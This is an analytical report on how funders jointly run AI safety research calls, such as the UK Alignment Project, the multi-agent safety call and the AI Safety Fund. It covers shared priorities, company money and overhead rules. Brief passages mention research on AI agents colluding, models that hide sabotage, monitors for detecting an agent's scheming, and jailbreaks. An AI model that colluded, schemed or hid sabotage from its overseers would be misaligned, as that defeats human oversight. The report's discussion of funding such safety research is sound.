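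The institute hasn't given a reason. A general shortage of money seems an unlikely explanation, because a government spending plan in October added £120 million to the institute's funding, according to EconoTimes' *UK Sets £165 Million AI Biosecurity Plan Ahead of Budget* (2026). But the article doesn't mention alignment grants, and the institute may want the money for its own research.

Not holding the second round does some harm, even if UK AISI later replaces it with something better. The institute had already recruited 15 partners, written criteria and found reviewers, and a second round could have reused much of that work. Applicants who had planned for the summer had to look for other funding, and any partner that had set money aside had to wait or spend it on something else. Funders that aren't sure they will run another round would do better to announce a single call and say when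 they will decide about the next.

### The multi-agent safety call

The Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity that supports research on cooperation involving advanced AI, launched a call worth up to $10 million on 11 June 2026. Its partners on the call are Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) and Google's charitable arm, Google.org. The call covers interactions between AI agents that belong to different people or companies. Such agents might collude, for example, even if each one passed its safety tests alone.

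The Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA* (2026) sets out four research areas. The funders want realistic test environments, such as simulated marketplaces, and research on how groups of agents become volatile or gain abilities that no single agent has. They also want researchers to attack the systems that agents use to prove their identity or make binding commitments, and to find ways to monitor and control large numbers of agents.

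Three of the partners had already published work on these subjects. Google DeepMind had argued that highly capable AI might emerge from a network of specialised agents instead of a single model. ARIA had made a case for technology that lets agents make secure agreements without an intermediary, and the Cooperative AI Foundation had catalogued ways groups of agents can fail. The call's scope combines these ideas, so the partners could base their shared agenda on existing work.

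Schmidt Sciences manages the applications. Teams can apply in one of two tiers, for up to $300,000 or for $300,000 to $1 million, over one or two years. At the maximum awards, $10 million would pay for 10 large projects or 33 small ones. Companies can take part but can't lead a project. One criterion is whether a market failure makes commercial interests unlikely to solve the problem, which should help the funders avoid paying for work that AI companies would do anyway.

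The partners consider applications together, but one or more of them then pay for each project and can add their own conditions. For example, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, no more than 10% of an award paid for by Schmidt Sciences can go on indirect costs. This arrangement is close to a virtual pot, except that each funder picks projects that suit it instead of paying for applicants from its own country. It protects the funders' independence, but a good project could go unfunded because it doesn't suit any one of them. The published rules don't cover that case.

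The partners didn't say in the launch announcement how much each is contributing, or whether all of them are giving cash. Google DeepMind and Google.org belong to the same corporate group, so the call has at most four independent sources of money. Applications closed in August and the partners promised decisions in autumn 2026, but don't appear to have announced any awards by early December.

In 2026, the Astralis Foundation and Macroscopic Ventures opened a simpler joint call, *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*, for work on how countries other than the US and China can help make AI safe. It offers about $10 million, mostly in grants of $100,000 to $2 million. Astralis runs the call, and with only two funders, both private, there are fewer preferences and rules to reconcile. Applications closed on 23 October and final decisions are due within eight weeks, so some may not come until mid-December.

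### The AI Safety Fund

The AI Safety Fund is the oldest of the three main schemes and the only one in which funders pool their money. It began in October 2023 with more than $10 million. The Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund* names eight contributors, which are the Forum's four founding companies (Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI), Jaan Tallinn, Schmidt Sciences, and the Packard and McGovern foundations. The Forum doesn't say how much each one gave.

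At first, an outside nonprofit, the Meridian Institute, administered the AI Safety Fund, which mattered because the fund pays people to test the companies' own products. In the first round, in 2024, the fund invited particular researchers instead of holding an open competition. They worked on methods for measuring models' capabilities and risks, including red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. The Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants* (2024) limits funding to research on deployed versions of models.

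The fund then held open calls in late 2024 on biosecurity, cybersecurity, the evaluation of AI agents, and synthetic content (AI-generated text, images and sound). It received more than 100 proposals and awarded a total of over $5 million to 11 teams. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* (2025) lists a grant to Apollo Research for work on monitors that detect an AI agent's scheming from its outward behaviour, which is similar to the sabotage project. Other grants went to Morgan State University, to compare how people perform in cybersecurity work with and without AI tools, and to SecureBio, to test whether AI agents can carry out tasks that could lead to large-scale harm.

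In June 2025, between those calls and the announcement of the winners, the Meridian Institute said it was closing. The Forum took over the fund and the grants went ahead, but the fund lost the independent body between the companies and the people testing their models. The announcement mentions "a rigorous review process" but doesn't identify who made the final choices, or whether they made them before or after the handover.

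The Forum plans to spend the rest of the money on narrow projects aimed at urgent obstacles to safety research. It doesn't say how much remains. Narrow projects may be sensible if the balance is too small for another broad competition, but they also give the Forum more influence over the questions researchers ask. Contributors to a future pooled fund could avoid this problem by agreeing at the start who would replace the administrator and what would happen to unspent money.

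### Earlier efforts by public funders

The US National Science Foundation (NSF) and Open Philanthropy launched a joint programme, Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, before any of these schemes existed. It opened in 2023 with about $20 million for research on guaranteeing the safety of systems that contain machine-learning components. The NSF ran the competition and announced $10.9 million in awards that autumn. The programme gave Open Philanthropy a way to reach university researchers who knew the NSF's procedures but might never have applied to a private foundation. The NSF's partner on its newer programme, AI Forge, is DARPA. In November 2024, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, a group of government bodies, announced more than $11 million for research on the risks of synthetic content. The total was made up of separate pledges from governments and foundations, with no common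 competition. Part of the American share was to come through USAID, the foreign aid agency that the US government closed in 2025. The AI Safety Fund's calls in the winter of 2024–25 also covered synthetic content, but none of the 11 projects it later announced mentions the subject in its title.

### The schemes side by side

| Scheme | Design | Size | Who chose the projects | What it funded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
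| Alignment Project | Host body, with a reserved share for Canada | Over £27M | UK AISI's staff, panel and board, with partners free to add their own scores | About 60 projects in 8 countries |
| Multi-agent safety call | Virtual pot divided by funder | Up to $10M | The partners | No awards announced by early December 2026 |
| AI Safety Fund | Real common pot | Over $10M | The fund's administrator, though who made the final choices in 2025 is unclear | An invited first group, then 11 projects for over $5M |
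| NSF programme, 2023 | Host body | About $20M | NSF | $10.9M in first awards |
| Safety institutes' pledges, 2024 | Parallel funding | Over $11M | Each funder | Separate national and private programmes |

No public funder has paid into the only real common pot. This fits the pattern in Europe, where governments rarely give up control of their research money. Private funders have been more willing to let a public body choose which projects to fund, as Open Philanthropy did with the NSF and OpenAI did with UK AISI. A foundation that wants to work with a government will therefore probably have to join the government's call rather than persuade officials to pay into a private fund.

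### Did partners add money or relabel it?

A partner can add money to a joint call without increasing total funding for AI safety research. For example, a foundation might move £1 million into the call from its own safety grants. This may still help if the joint call chooses better projects than the foundation would have.

OpenAI's contribution to the Alignment Project is the clearest case of a partner enlarging a call. According to OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* (2026), its $7.5 million (£5.6 million) funded more projects that reviewers had already assessed and did not change the selection process. At the average award of £450,000, that would pay for about 12 projects. The whole £12 million of new money would pay for about 27, so without it the Alignment Project might have funded only 33. These estimates are rough because some of the total may be credits and UK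 AISI might have found money elsewhere.

It is harder to know what OpenAI would otherwise have done with its $7.5 million. It might have spent the money on its own safety team, on other outside researchers or on something unrelated to safety. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund and Schmidt Sciences already gave grants for AI safety, so most of what they put into the Alignment Project would probably have gone to safety research anyway. More of Microsoft's contribution may have been new money for safety research, because the company is better known for developing AI than for giving grants to outside safety researchers.

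The Canadian money looks more like existing funding under a new label. CIFAR runs a research programme for the Canadian AI Safety Institute, and Brooks of CIFAR counts the four Alignment Project grants among that programme's 16 projects. The programme existed to fund Canadian safety research, so it would probably have spent the C$660,000 on similar work without the British call. Adding CIFAR's 16 projects to UK AISI's 60 would probably count these four twice.

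Some of the British money may have moved between public budgets as well. The UK government funds UK AISI and two of the Alignment Project's founding partners, UK Research and Innovation and ARIA. At the launch, an ARIA representative said the project complemented ARIA's existing Safeguarded AI programme. If ARIA paid for Alignment Project grants from that programme's budget, its contribution added no new public money. Publishing how much each partner gave, and from which budget, would settle most of these questions with little effort.

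A good part of the four companies' money in the AI Safety Fund may have been new to independent research, because they probably wouldn't otherwise have paid outsiders to test their models in quite the same way. But Schmidt Sciences and Tallinn were already important funders of AI safety. In 2025, both also supported FAR.AI, one of the 11 grantees, outside the pool (Tallinn did so through the Survival and Flourishing Fund).

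### Did the calls reach new researchers?

The Alignment Project's winners include economists, physicists and cognitive scientists from outside the small group of specialist safety organisations. Bergemann and Morris are known for their work in the economics of information, and Silverstein for work in theoretical physics. The institute's research sponsors may have been especially useful to these researchers, because a physicist may have a relevant method without knowing which alignment problems it could help to solve.

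Researchers who are new to alignment can already have ties to the funder. Three of the four Canadian project leaders already held Canada CIFAR AI Chairs; the exception was Yonatan Kahn, a physicist at the University of Toronto. LawZero was already devoted entirely to alignment. To measure how many newcomers the project reached, someone would need to check whether each of the 60 teams had published on AI safety or received money for it before July 2025. The count of 466 institutions that applied doesn't show this, because a university can have one experienced alignment group and hundreds of researchers who have never worked on the subject.

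The AI Safety Fund's 11 grantees are similarly mixed. Apollo Research, FAR.AI and SecureBio were established safety organisations that could have applied to several other funders. Morgan State University and the California Institute of Technology appear less often on safety funders' lists. The fund's first round was by invitation only, which probably favoured people its advisers already knew, so the later open calls gave outsiders a much better chance.

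It also matters whether newcomers stay in the field. An economist might take a one-year grant, write a paper on alignment and return to other work. The Alignment Project's grants last one year by default, and most began in 2026, so nobody can tell yet how many of the people it recruited will still be working on alignment in 2028. Without a second round, some may also struggle to find funding to continue.

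### What a comparison group could show

None of these schemes appears to have published an evaluation of its effects. Even many good papers from the 60 Alignment Project teams wouldn't show that the grants made the difference, because reviewers chose those teams partly for their ability to write good papers, and we don't know what the teams would have done without the money.

The 41 shortlisted teams that didn't win funding are the best available comparison for the 60 that did. If 70% of the funded teams and 40% of the unfunded ones were still working on alignment in 2029, the margin of error on that 30-point gap would be about 19 points, so chance alone would be an unlikely explanation. But the funded teams also had better reviews, and some of them would have stayed in the field anyway.

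An evaluator could reduce this problem by comparing only the teams just above and just below the cut-off, where the reviewers saw little difference. But with 15 teams on each side, the margin of error would grow to about 34 points, too wide to detect even a 30-point effect reliably. Combining several rounds that used the same criteria would provide enough teams. Funders could get better evidence by drawing lots among proposals that reviewers rate as equally good, though a minister may find a lottery hard to defend.

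Comparing funded and unfunded teams would show whether the money helped, but not whether it helped that the funders gave it jointly. To test that, an evaluator would need to look at similar projects that a single funder had chosen and paid for. UK AISI's Challenge Fund is one possible comparison, although its grants are much smaller. Some of the benefit of a joint call may also come from teams that wouldn't have applied to any funder alone, and there is no natural comparison group for their projects.

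UK AISI could get evidence much sooner on whether the 60 winners needed the Alignment Project's money by asking the 41 unsuccessful teams whether they found other funding or dropped the work. If most found another funder within a year, the winners might well have done so too, and the Alignment Project's main effect would have been to free other funders' money for other research. If most dropped the work, the Alignment Project probably paid for research that nobody else would have funded, and the rejected proposals would be a good place for another funder to start.

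## Shared priorities: how much funders must agree on before they fund together

The Alignment Project's funders include public bodies from three countries, AI companies and private foundations. They have given different reasons for taking part but still ran a joint call.

### Three levels of agreement

Funders can agree on which projects to fund, on the scope of the research they will consider, or on why the research matters, and they can agree on one of these while disagreeing on the others. For example, three funders might support the same project on AI models that hide their sabotage, each for a different reason. A foundation might fear that such a model could one day cause a catastrophe, a government institute might worry that a hostile state would exploit it, and a company might want the research because customers won't pay for code they can't trust. Two foundations that both fear a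 catastrophe, however, may have no projects in common because one pays only for technical research and the other only for work on law.

Funders have to agree on the scope of a joint call before it opens. They later use the ranking of proposals to settle which projects to fund, and may never discuss their reasons.

### Does a joint call need shared priorities?

The argument that it does has three premises:

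1. A joint call has one scope and one selection process for all its funders.
2. Funders can agree on a scope only if they want the research for the same reasons.
3. A funder should join a shared selection process only if it would have ranked the proposals in much the same way.

If all three are true, funders with different priorities should stay out of joint calls.

The first premise is true more or less by definition, but funders who share one process can still judge applications differently. Partners in the Alignment Project may score full applications by their own criteria. The UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* adds that companies that apply face extra terms, which depend on the funding partners' requirements.

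Funders can support the same project for different reasons, as the Alignment Project shows. At the launch, the UK government talked about national security and the benefits of AI. Its AI minister later called trust "one of the biggest barriers to AI adoption", according to the UK government. The Government of Canada (2025) also mentioned adoption and trust, as well as building up the country's AI industry. Lowey (2025) reported in *Canadian AI Safety Institute aims to build community of researchers* that Canada's safety research programme had planned to start with known and emerging risks rather than the possibility that AI threatens human survival. OpenAI wanted outsiders to explore ideas that would still matter if today's main methods stopped working.

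The UK AI Security Institute describes the coalition as a sign of "growing global consensus" that alignment is urgent. The partners' statements suggest that they agree more on the subject than on the reasons for funding it, though these are public statements, and a minister will naturally stress jobs and growth in a press release.

The third premise is partly true. Suppose the foundation and the institute have $5 million each. If they work separately, all of the foundation's money and 40% of the institute's go to projects the foundation values, for a total of $7 million. A joint call with the same $10 million is better for the foundation only if more than 70% of the money goes to such projects.

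If the call funded half of each funder's list, the foundation would get the same $7 million. It gains when the panel picks projects that both funders value over projects that only one likes. The two rankings can therefore differ a good deal, as long as enough proposals do well on both. A joint call may also save staff time or attract better applicants, which would lower the 70% threshold, but the work of negotiating it would raise the threshold.

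### Ranking and renewal

Funders who did not discuss why the research matters often have to do so when they rank proposals. Suppose the foundation weights catastrophic risk at 80% and the reliability of current products at 20%, while the institute weights them at 30% and 70%. The scores below are invented.

| Proposal | Catastrophic risk | Current reliability | Foundation's score | Institute's score | Average |
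|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting sabotage | 9 | 4 | 8.0 | 5.5 | 6.75 |
| Measuring rare failures | 7 | 8 | 7.2 | 7.7 | 7.45 |
| Reducing chatbot errors | 3 | 10 | 4.4 | 7.9 | 6.15 |

If each funder can afford one project and they choose separately, the foundation funds the project on sabotage and the institute funds the one on chatbot errors. A joint panel that averages their scores picks the projects on rare failures and sabotage. The joint choice has a higher total value when both funders' scores are added together, but only the foundation gains from it. The value of the two funded projects rises from 12.4 to 15.2 by the foundation's scoring and falls from 13.4 to 13.2 by the institute's.

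Funders can avoid some of this trouble by agreeing on the weights before they see any applications, because afterwards everyone knows which weights favour which proposals. If the funders never discuss weights, reviewers still have to apply some, and each may apply different ones.

Funders who join a call for different reasons may also disagree about whether to renew it, even when they look at the same 60 projects. A paper proving that a training method is safe under certain assumptions might please a foundation that worries about superintelligence, but give a minister little to show on public trust or adoption. UK AISI hasn't explained why the Alignment Project's second round didn't open, so there is no evidence that this happened there. Funders could reduce the risk by deciding at the start what each would need to see before renewing, and collecting that information from grantees.

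### Three test cases

Almost every AI safety funder could support a good method for evaluating models. For example, one of the Alignment Project's Canadian grants pays for Bei Jiang's work at the University of Alberta on estimating the rates of very rare failures, such as jailbreaks, in which a user tricks a model into ignoring its safety rules. According to Brooks, without such estimates it is impossible to compare models, set safety standards or measure whether a model has got worse. Funders can support Jiang's work without agreeing on why it matters most. A regulator needs to set standards, a company needs to check its new versions, and a foundation may care most about the rare failure that causes a disaster.

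A study critical of a partner company is a harder case. Suppose a laboratory proposes to test whether OpenAI's safety claims about a particular model are true, and to publish the results whatever they are. The project is within the scope of the Alignment Project, and the published rules don't mention a veto for partners. But applicants must show that their work is "actionable", and reviewers consider whether it fits industry or regulatory needs. A reviewer could count the study as useful to regulators or as unhelpful to industry. If the laboratory needs internal records or an unreleased model, OpenAI can also stop the study by refusing access. Some researchers may never apply, because they assume that a call that lists OpenAI as a partner won't pay for criticism of the company.

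A joint call can support some kinds of work on slowing AI development. A public funder that doesn't favour a pause might still support technical research on how to verify that a company has paused a large training run, because that research could also help governments enforce other rules. A campaign for a pause would be harder to fund jointly. The AI Security Institute accepts non-technical proposals but doesn't let grantees spend its money on lobbying. The UK government presents alignment research as a way to speed up the adoption of AI, and OpenAI's stated approach is to keep releasing more capable models while strengthening the safeguards, so neither could easily fund such a campaign. A foundation that considers a slowdown the most important goal will need to fund much of this work outside joint calls.

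Funders can also start alone and invite others to join. The company that runs the Survival and Flourishing Fund's rounds is offering a prize of $5–20 million for getting leading AI companies to inspect one another, under independent supervision, for security risks before they release new models. Without needing anyone else's agreement, Jaan Tallinn has guaranteed $5 million and offered to add $1 for every $2 from other funders, up to another $5 million. The prize would reach its maximum if others gave $10 million.

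### Ways to fund together with only partial agreement

*Reserved contributions* let a funder join a call while limiting what its own money can pay for. Canada, for example, had to be comfortable with only the four Canadian projects of the roughly 60 in the Alignment Project. A funder could also reserve money for a subject, such as control research, or for a type of recipient, such as universities. However, a reservation changes which projects are funded only if it exceeds what the panel would have spent on those projects anyway. If the panel would have given $4 million to control research, a $3 million reservation for it only lets the funder say where its money went.

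*Separate themes* help when funders or evaluators disagree about values. The Survival and Flourishing Fund created tracks for freedom and fairness in 2024, each with its own evaluators. It explains that some values end up with mainly left-leaning or mainly right-leaning champions. According to its *S-Process Tracks* (2026), evaluators in every track can consider every eligible application, so applicants don't have to guess which track's evaluators will favour them. The fund separates climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement further, in theme rounds that require an extra form (*SFF-2026 S-Process Grant Round Application Announcement*). Each theme needs enough evaluators and money, so a small call can't have many themes.

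*Opt-outs by project* let a funder decline to pay for particular winners. For its 2026 round, the Survival and Flourishing Fund lists $69,000 from Tallinn and $339,000 from Moskovitz for the Center for Open Science, and $121,000 for the Centre for AI Security and Access, all from Tallinn. The two donors could use the same applications and evaluators even if they valued these organisations very differently.

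Letting a funder opt out of paying for certain projects may have no effect on which projects get funded. Suppose a foundation puts $5 million into a joint call, an institute $3 million and a company $2 million. The company won't pay for a $900,000 study that criticises it. The organisers can charge that study to the foundation and use the company's money for evaluation methods instead. All the winners can still be funded as long as the projects the company rejects cost no more than $8 million in total. If the institute and the company both refuse to pay for research on slowing AI, that research can get at most $5 million. Opting out protects funders from defending a grant they dislike, but their money still frees the foundation's money for it. A minister who objects to that should stay out of the call. The organisers can only plan this way if each funder names the kinds of project it won't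 support before the ranking is ready.

With no vetoes, a project needs one strong supporter rather than everyone's approval. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *S-Process for making grant recommendations* describes a system in which the funders agree on four to twelve evaluators. Larks, on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that an application gets funded if any one evaluator really likes it, unless the others can persuade that evaluator otherwise. Funders in this system have to agree on who will judge, which is easier than agreeing on what is worth funding. Having no vetoes suits the study of OpenAI's safety claims, because an evaluator who dislikes the study can't block it. It is a poor rule for research that could itself be dangerous, where requiring a second approval makes more sense.

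### AI company money

AI companies can make a joint call much larger, as OpenAI did with the Alignment Project. They can also supply computing power and staff who know which safety methods would work in a real product. OpenAI says some alignment research depends on access to the most advanced models and large amounts of computing power, which outsiders rarely have.

Companies have so far offered more limited access than that might suggest. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* reports that AWS and Anthropic would supply computing resources, and the AI Security Institute mentions credits for using models over the internet. These help a laboratory run many experiments on released models, but they don't reveal how a company trained a model or what an unreleased one can do. City AM's *UK backs global AI safety plan with AWS and Anthropic* reports that, when the project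 began, some researchers doubted that voluntary coalitions could keep pace with the technology while private companies controlled access to the most powerful systems.

The main objection is that a company has a financial interest in what researchers find. The company can affect a call without interfering in any individual decision. Its staff may help set the scope, for example, so that the call covers methods for making models safer but leaves out research on whether the company keeps its promises. A host that hopes for another £5.6 million next year also has a reason to avoid embarrassing the donor, even if nobody makes a threat.

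Personal ties can create similar problems. Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, sat on OpenAI's board while advising the Alignment Project at its launch, seven months before OpenAI joined as a funder. There is no sign that Kolter did anything improper. But stepping aside from individual grant decisions wouldn't fully resolve such a conflict, because the project's advisers also help guide the research direction.

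Mark Boost, who runs the British cloud company Civo, raises a different concern in Capacity's *OpenAI and Microsoft boost UK AI Alignment Project* (2026). He welcomes the research funding but warns against relying too much on foreign technology companies. Civo competes with Amazon and Microsoft for customers, so he also has a commercial interest in reducing that reliance.

The schemes have published several safeguards. OpenAI's promise not to influence the Alignment Project's selection process is fairly credible, because reviewers had already assessed the proposals. The same promise would offer less protection in a new round, where OpenAI could be present when the partners choose the scope. Renaissance Philanthropy helps administer OpenAI's grant, and UK AISI's independent assessment panel offers some further protection. The AI Safety Fund's outside administrator also offered some protection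 until it closed.

The largest gap concerns publication. UK AISI told applicants to check with the funder before releasing results, and said any restrictions on publishing would depend on the project and the source of the money. That is too vague for research on a partner's products. A joint call with company money should guarantee every grantee the right to publish, with at most a short, fixed delay for repairing a security problem. Companies could also pay their full contribution before the host chooses any projects, so they couldn't withhold money over a grant they disliked.

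None of these schemes has published evidence on whether company money changed which projects won. Refusing such money, as Astralis does, protects independence but would have cost the Alignment Project roughly a fifth of its total. A reasonable compromise is to accept it for evaluation methods and basic theory, and pay for investigations of particular companies from other sources. Redwood Research, whose chief scientist helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in, shows that this can work. In September 2026, Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* announced that its grantmakers had recommended more than $70 million for Redwood over two years, which they could do without any AI company's agreement.

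### Humanity AI: a coalition with other concerns

Ten American foundations, including Ford, MacArthur and Mellon, launched Humanity AI in October 2025 and plan to spend $500 million over five years. They want ordinary people to have more say over AI, which they think a few companies now control. The MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI* lists five subjects: democracy, education, culture, work and security. Each foundation promises to fund at least one.

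Humanity AI's members share a reason for acting but work on different subjects. This is roughly the opposite of the Alignment Project, whose partners have different reasons for supporting work on the same subject. In Fast Company's *Big Philanthropy teams up to take on Big AI*, MacArthur's president says that the members "each have a slightly different angle on it". They make some grants separately, with input from the group, and others from a pooled fund.

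The pool is small so far. The Mellon Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* (2026) describes $8 million in first grants and $10 million for an open call, together less than 4% of the $500 million. Even funders who agree on their overall purpose may prefer to control most of their money themselves.

Humanity AI's first grants included $500,000 each for the AI Now Institute, which studies the AI industry's effects on work, the climate and government, and TechEquity, which tries to hold technology companies responsible for economic harm. Humanity AI can fund critics of the industry more easily than a funding call that has AI companies among its partners.

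However, Humanity AI would be a poor partner for most technical safety research. Its *Open Call for Proposals* (2026) supports American projects led by the communities that AI affects, such as workers, students and artists. It excludes research-only projects, so the sabotage project wouldn't qualify. The call also favours open models, which anyone can download and modify. Some AI safety funders would object to that, because nobody can recall a dangerous model once people have copied it.

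The two groups overlap on testing. Humanity AI's call accepts evaluations and methods for auditing AI systems, so the coalition and an AI safety foundation could run a small joint call on auditing and keep the rest of their work separate. A funder can also belong to both groups. The Packard Foundation is a member of Humanity AI and contributed to the AI Safety Fund alongside four AI companies.

### Dividing the field

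Funders with different priorities can often do more good by dividing the field than by looking for a scope they all accept. In *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders*, Coefficient Giving says that Good Ventures, its main source of money, chooses not to support some excellent projects. It gives the example of some conservative groups that might do useful work on AI policy but not be a good fit for Good Ventures. A donor whom conservatives trust could fund those groups without having to persuade Good Ventures.

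In policy work, the source of a group's money also affects what it can achieve. A right-of-centre group gains credibility from right-of-centre funders, and a group working on European policy gains it from European ones. Pooling everyone's money would lose that advantage, which is one reason Coefficient usually advises other donors on their own giving instead of setting up pooled funds.

Coefficient estimates that it can typically recommend grants to outside donors that are 2 to 5 times as cost-effective as the least valuable AI safety grants Good Ventures still makes. If that is right, a joint call with Good Ventures would have to be unusually good to compete with the grants Coefficient recommends.

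The estimate deserves some caution, because Coefficient didn't publish the calculation and wants more donors to come to it for advice. It also compares a selected list of opportunities with Good Ventures' weakest grants, so it is weak evidence of how outside donors compare with Good Ventures on average. The ratio may also have changed since the essay was published in October 2025. Coefficient's spending on AI safety has since grown sharply, which may have raised the ratio by pushing Good Ventures into less valuable grants, but new donors may have lowered it by taking some of the best opportunities outside Good Ventures' scope. The direction of the claim is still plausible, because the first donor in a neglected area can usually choose from the best projects there.

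Part of the advantage comes from grantees that want to limit their dependence on Good Ventures. If an organisation takes no more than half its money from Good Ventures, each dollar from someone else lets it accept one more dollar from Good Ventures. With a limit of 40%, each outside dollar lets it accept about 67 cents more. This works even if the outside donor doesn't share Good Ventures' reasons or talk to it at all.

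Dividing the field too strictly would be a mistake. Coefficient admits it was slow to recognise that progress in AI had made technical safety research more valuable, and it was glad that the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund had already been funding such work independently. If the two had agreed that only Coefficient would handle technical research, that work might have had to wait. Funders should use a division to decide who looks first at each subject, while leaving everyone free to fund good projects outside their own area.

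Shared advice can also undo some of the benefit of having separate donors. Coefficient's partnerships team was advising more than 20 donors in 2025, and *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* mentions money from dozens of other funders in 2026. If most of them follow the same adviser, they may share its blind spots even when their grants go to different places. Coefficient welcomes independent advisers such as Longview. It could also help donors who never ask for its advice by publishing a list of the kinds of project Good Ventures won't fund and keeping it current.

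## Compatible processes: the legal, financial and review rules that must fit together

Suppose the foundation and the institute both approve the sabotage project, which is based at a British university. The UK AI Security Institute asked winners of the Alignment Project to sign their agreements within two weeks and ideally start work within another two weeks. An American foundation may need up to 90 days to establish that the university counts as a charity under US law. Until then, the laboratory has only half the money and can't safely hire anyone.

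Clashes like this are common because most funders wrote their rules for grants they would pay for alone. Funders can usually work around these clashes if they compare rules before the call opens.

### Who can legally pay whom

A public body may need specific permission to accept a gift. The law that created the US National Science Foundation lets it accept donations only if the donor sets no restriction except that the money be used for the agency's general purposes, so a foundation that wanted a veto over individual grants would probably have to pay for those grants itself.

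When an American private foundation gives to a body that isn't a public charity, such as a company, tax rules require it to take "expenditure responsibility". The foundation must investigate the recipient, sign an agreement on its use of the money, collect reports and report to the tax authority. If it fails to do this, it owes a tax of 20% of the grant. For a foreign nonprofit, it can instead obtain an "equivalency determination", a finding that the recipient is equivalent to an American public charity. Coefficient Giving's *Frequently Asked Questions (Institutions)* gives 45–90 days as the usual time for either process, though a foundation can buy a certificate if the recipient already has a current one.

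The organisation that chooses a grant may not be the one that pays it. Coefficient typically recommends grants for other legal entities to make, including donor-advised funds at two outside charities, which carry out their own checks. More than 99% of its recommended grants have gone through, so a grant it recommends is very likely to be made. But a public funder that needs a binding commitment has to get it from the entity that holds the money.

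A laboratory can also lose a public grant if it has already won a private one for the same work. When a university accepts money from UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), which runs Britain's research councils, it confirms that the grant holder hasn't already won competitive funding for the same research project. UKRI can terminate the grant if this turns out to be false. A laboratory that wins a foundation's competition and then sends UKRI the same proposal may therefore be breaking the rule. UKRI does let an outside partner pay part of a project's cost, so the foundation should appear in the application as a partner that pays for a defined part of the work. The Alignment Project, by contrast, lets applicants have other funders as long as they declare them.

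### Who may apply, and from where

The Alignment Project accepts applications from companies, but Britain's Subsidy Control Act 2022 limits how much public money some of them can receive. In August 2025, the AI Security Institute told applicants that an enterprise must not have received more than £315,000 of "minimal financial assistance", a category of small subsidy, over three financial years. The limit generally doesn't affect universities or nonprofits, because an enterprise is an organisation that sells goods or services on a market.

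Under the Act, the new grant counts towards the limit too. A start-up that has already received £250,000 can receive only £65,000 more by this route. A foundation could pay for the rest of the start-up's project directly, because private gifts aren't subsidies. But if the foundation gave its money to the government to pass on, that money might count as a subsidy.

Lightcone Commons takes applications from companies, charities and individuals, and lets each funder restrict whom it pays. It arranges for a charity to receive the money on behalf of individuals whose work qualifies as charitable. The Alignment Project requires the lead applicant to have an employment contract with the host organisation for the whole grant period, which rules out most PhD students from leading. Independent researchers can apply, and the project may match them with a host. A joint call could accommodate both systems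 by requiring every winner to have a host and helping those without one to find one.

Funders' country restrictions also differ. Under a ministerial directive, UKRI won't support new collaborative projects with Russia. Lightcone Commons' *Apply for funding* warns applicants in Russia and India that it probably can't pay them. A commenter on *Lightcone Commons* argues that Indian law restricts foreign donations but not payments for services, so a research contract might work there where a grant would not. Habryka replied that he would look into it.

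### Overheads

Overheads, or indirect costs, are what a university spends on things like buildings, administration and shared IT that support many projects. Funders' rules on overheads differ so much that two grants that seem to cover a project can leave the university with a large bill.

For example, a project might have direct costs of £500,000 and overheads of £300,000, for a full cost of £800,000. If UKRI and a foundation agree to take half each, UKRI pays 80% of the full cost of its half, or £320,000. The foundation pays its half of the direct costs plus 10% of that amount, or £275,000. Together they pay £595,000, which leaves the university £205,000 short.

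Both rates are current. UKRI's *Research financial sustainability* (2026) confirms that it typically pays 80% and the university covers the other 20%. Coefficient Giving's *Policy on Indirect Costs* limits universities to 10% of direct costs. UKRI might pay more than £320,000, though, because it pays 80% of the full cost of the resources a project still needs after a partner's contribution. If UKRI treats the foundation as covering half the work, the sum above is right. If it subtracts the foundation's £275,000 in cash, £525,000 of cost remains, UKRI pays £420,000 and the university is only £105,000 short. The university needs to settle this with UKRI before the funders finalise their budgets.

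The next table shows how much each funder would pay under its own rules if it funded the whole project alone, assuming the £500,000 in direct costs is split equally between staff and computing. The Alignment Project's options come from AISI's *The Alignment Project Cost Guidance*, and ARIA's come from its eligible expenditure guidance (ARIA, 2026).

| Rule | Funder pays | University is short by |
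|---|---|---|
| UKRI: 80% of full cost | £640,000 | £160,000 |
| ARIA: 25% of staff costs plus 5% of other costs | £575,000 | £225,000 |
| Schmidt Sciences: up to 10% of the award | £556,000 | £244,000 |
| Alignment Project: 20% of staff costs | £550,000 | £250,000 |
| Coefficient: up to 10% of direct costs | £550,000 | £250,000 |
| ARIA or Alignment Project: university's own calculation, if accepted in full | £800,000 | £0 |

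Schmidt Sciences and Coefficient both limit overheads to 10%, but Schmidt Sciences measures the limit against the whole award and Coefficient measures it against direct costs. A $100 grant with $10 of overheads therefore meets Schmidt Sciences' limit but slightly exceeds Coefficient's, because $10 is about 11% of the $90 in direct costs.

ARIA and Schmidt Sciences are partners in a joint call on multi-agent safety. If ARIA applied its usual rules to the call, a university could recover all its overheads or less than a fifth of them, depending on which partner funded its proposal.

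Harvard FAS's *Indirect Costs* explains that when a funder doesn't cover overheads, the university diverts money from other priorities. UKRI has found that some universities also ask for less than a project will cost, to look competitive. Funders therefore shouldn't treat the shortfall as a free contribution from the university.

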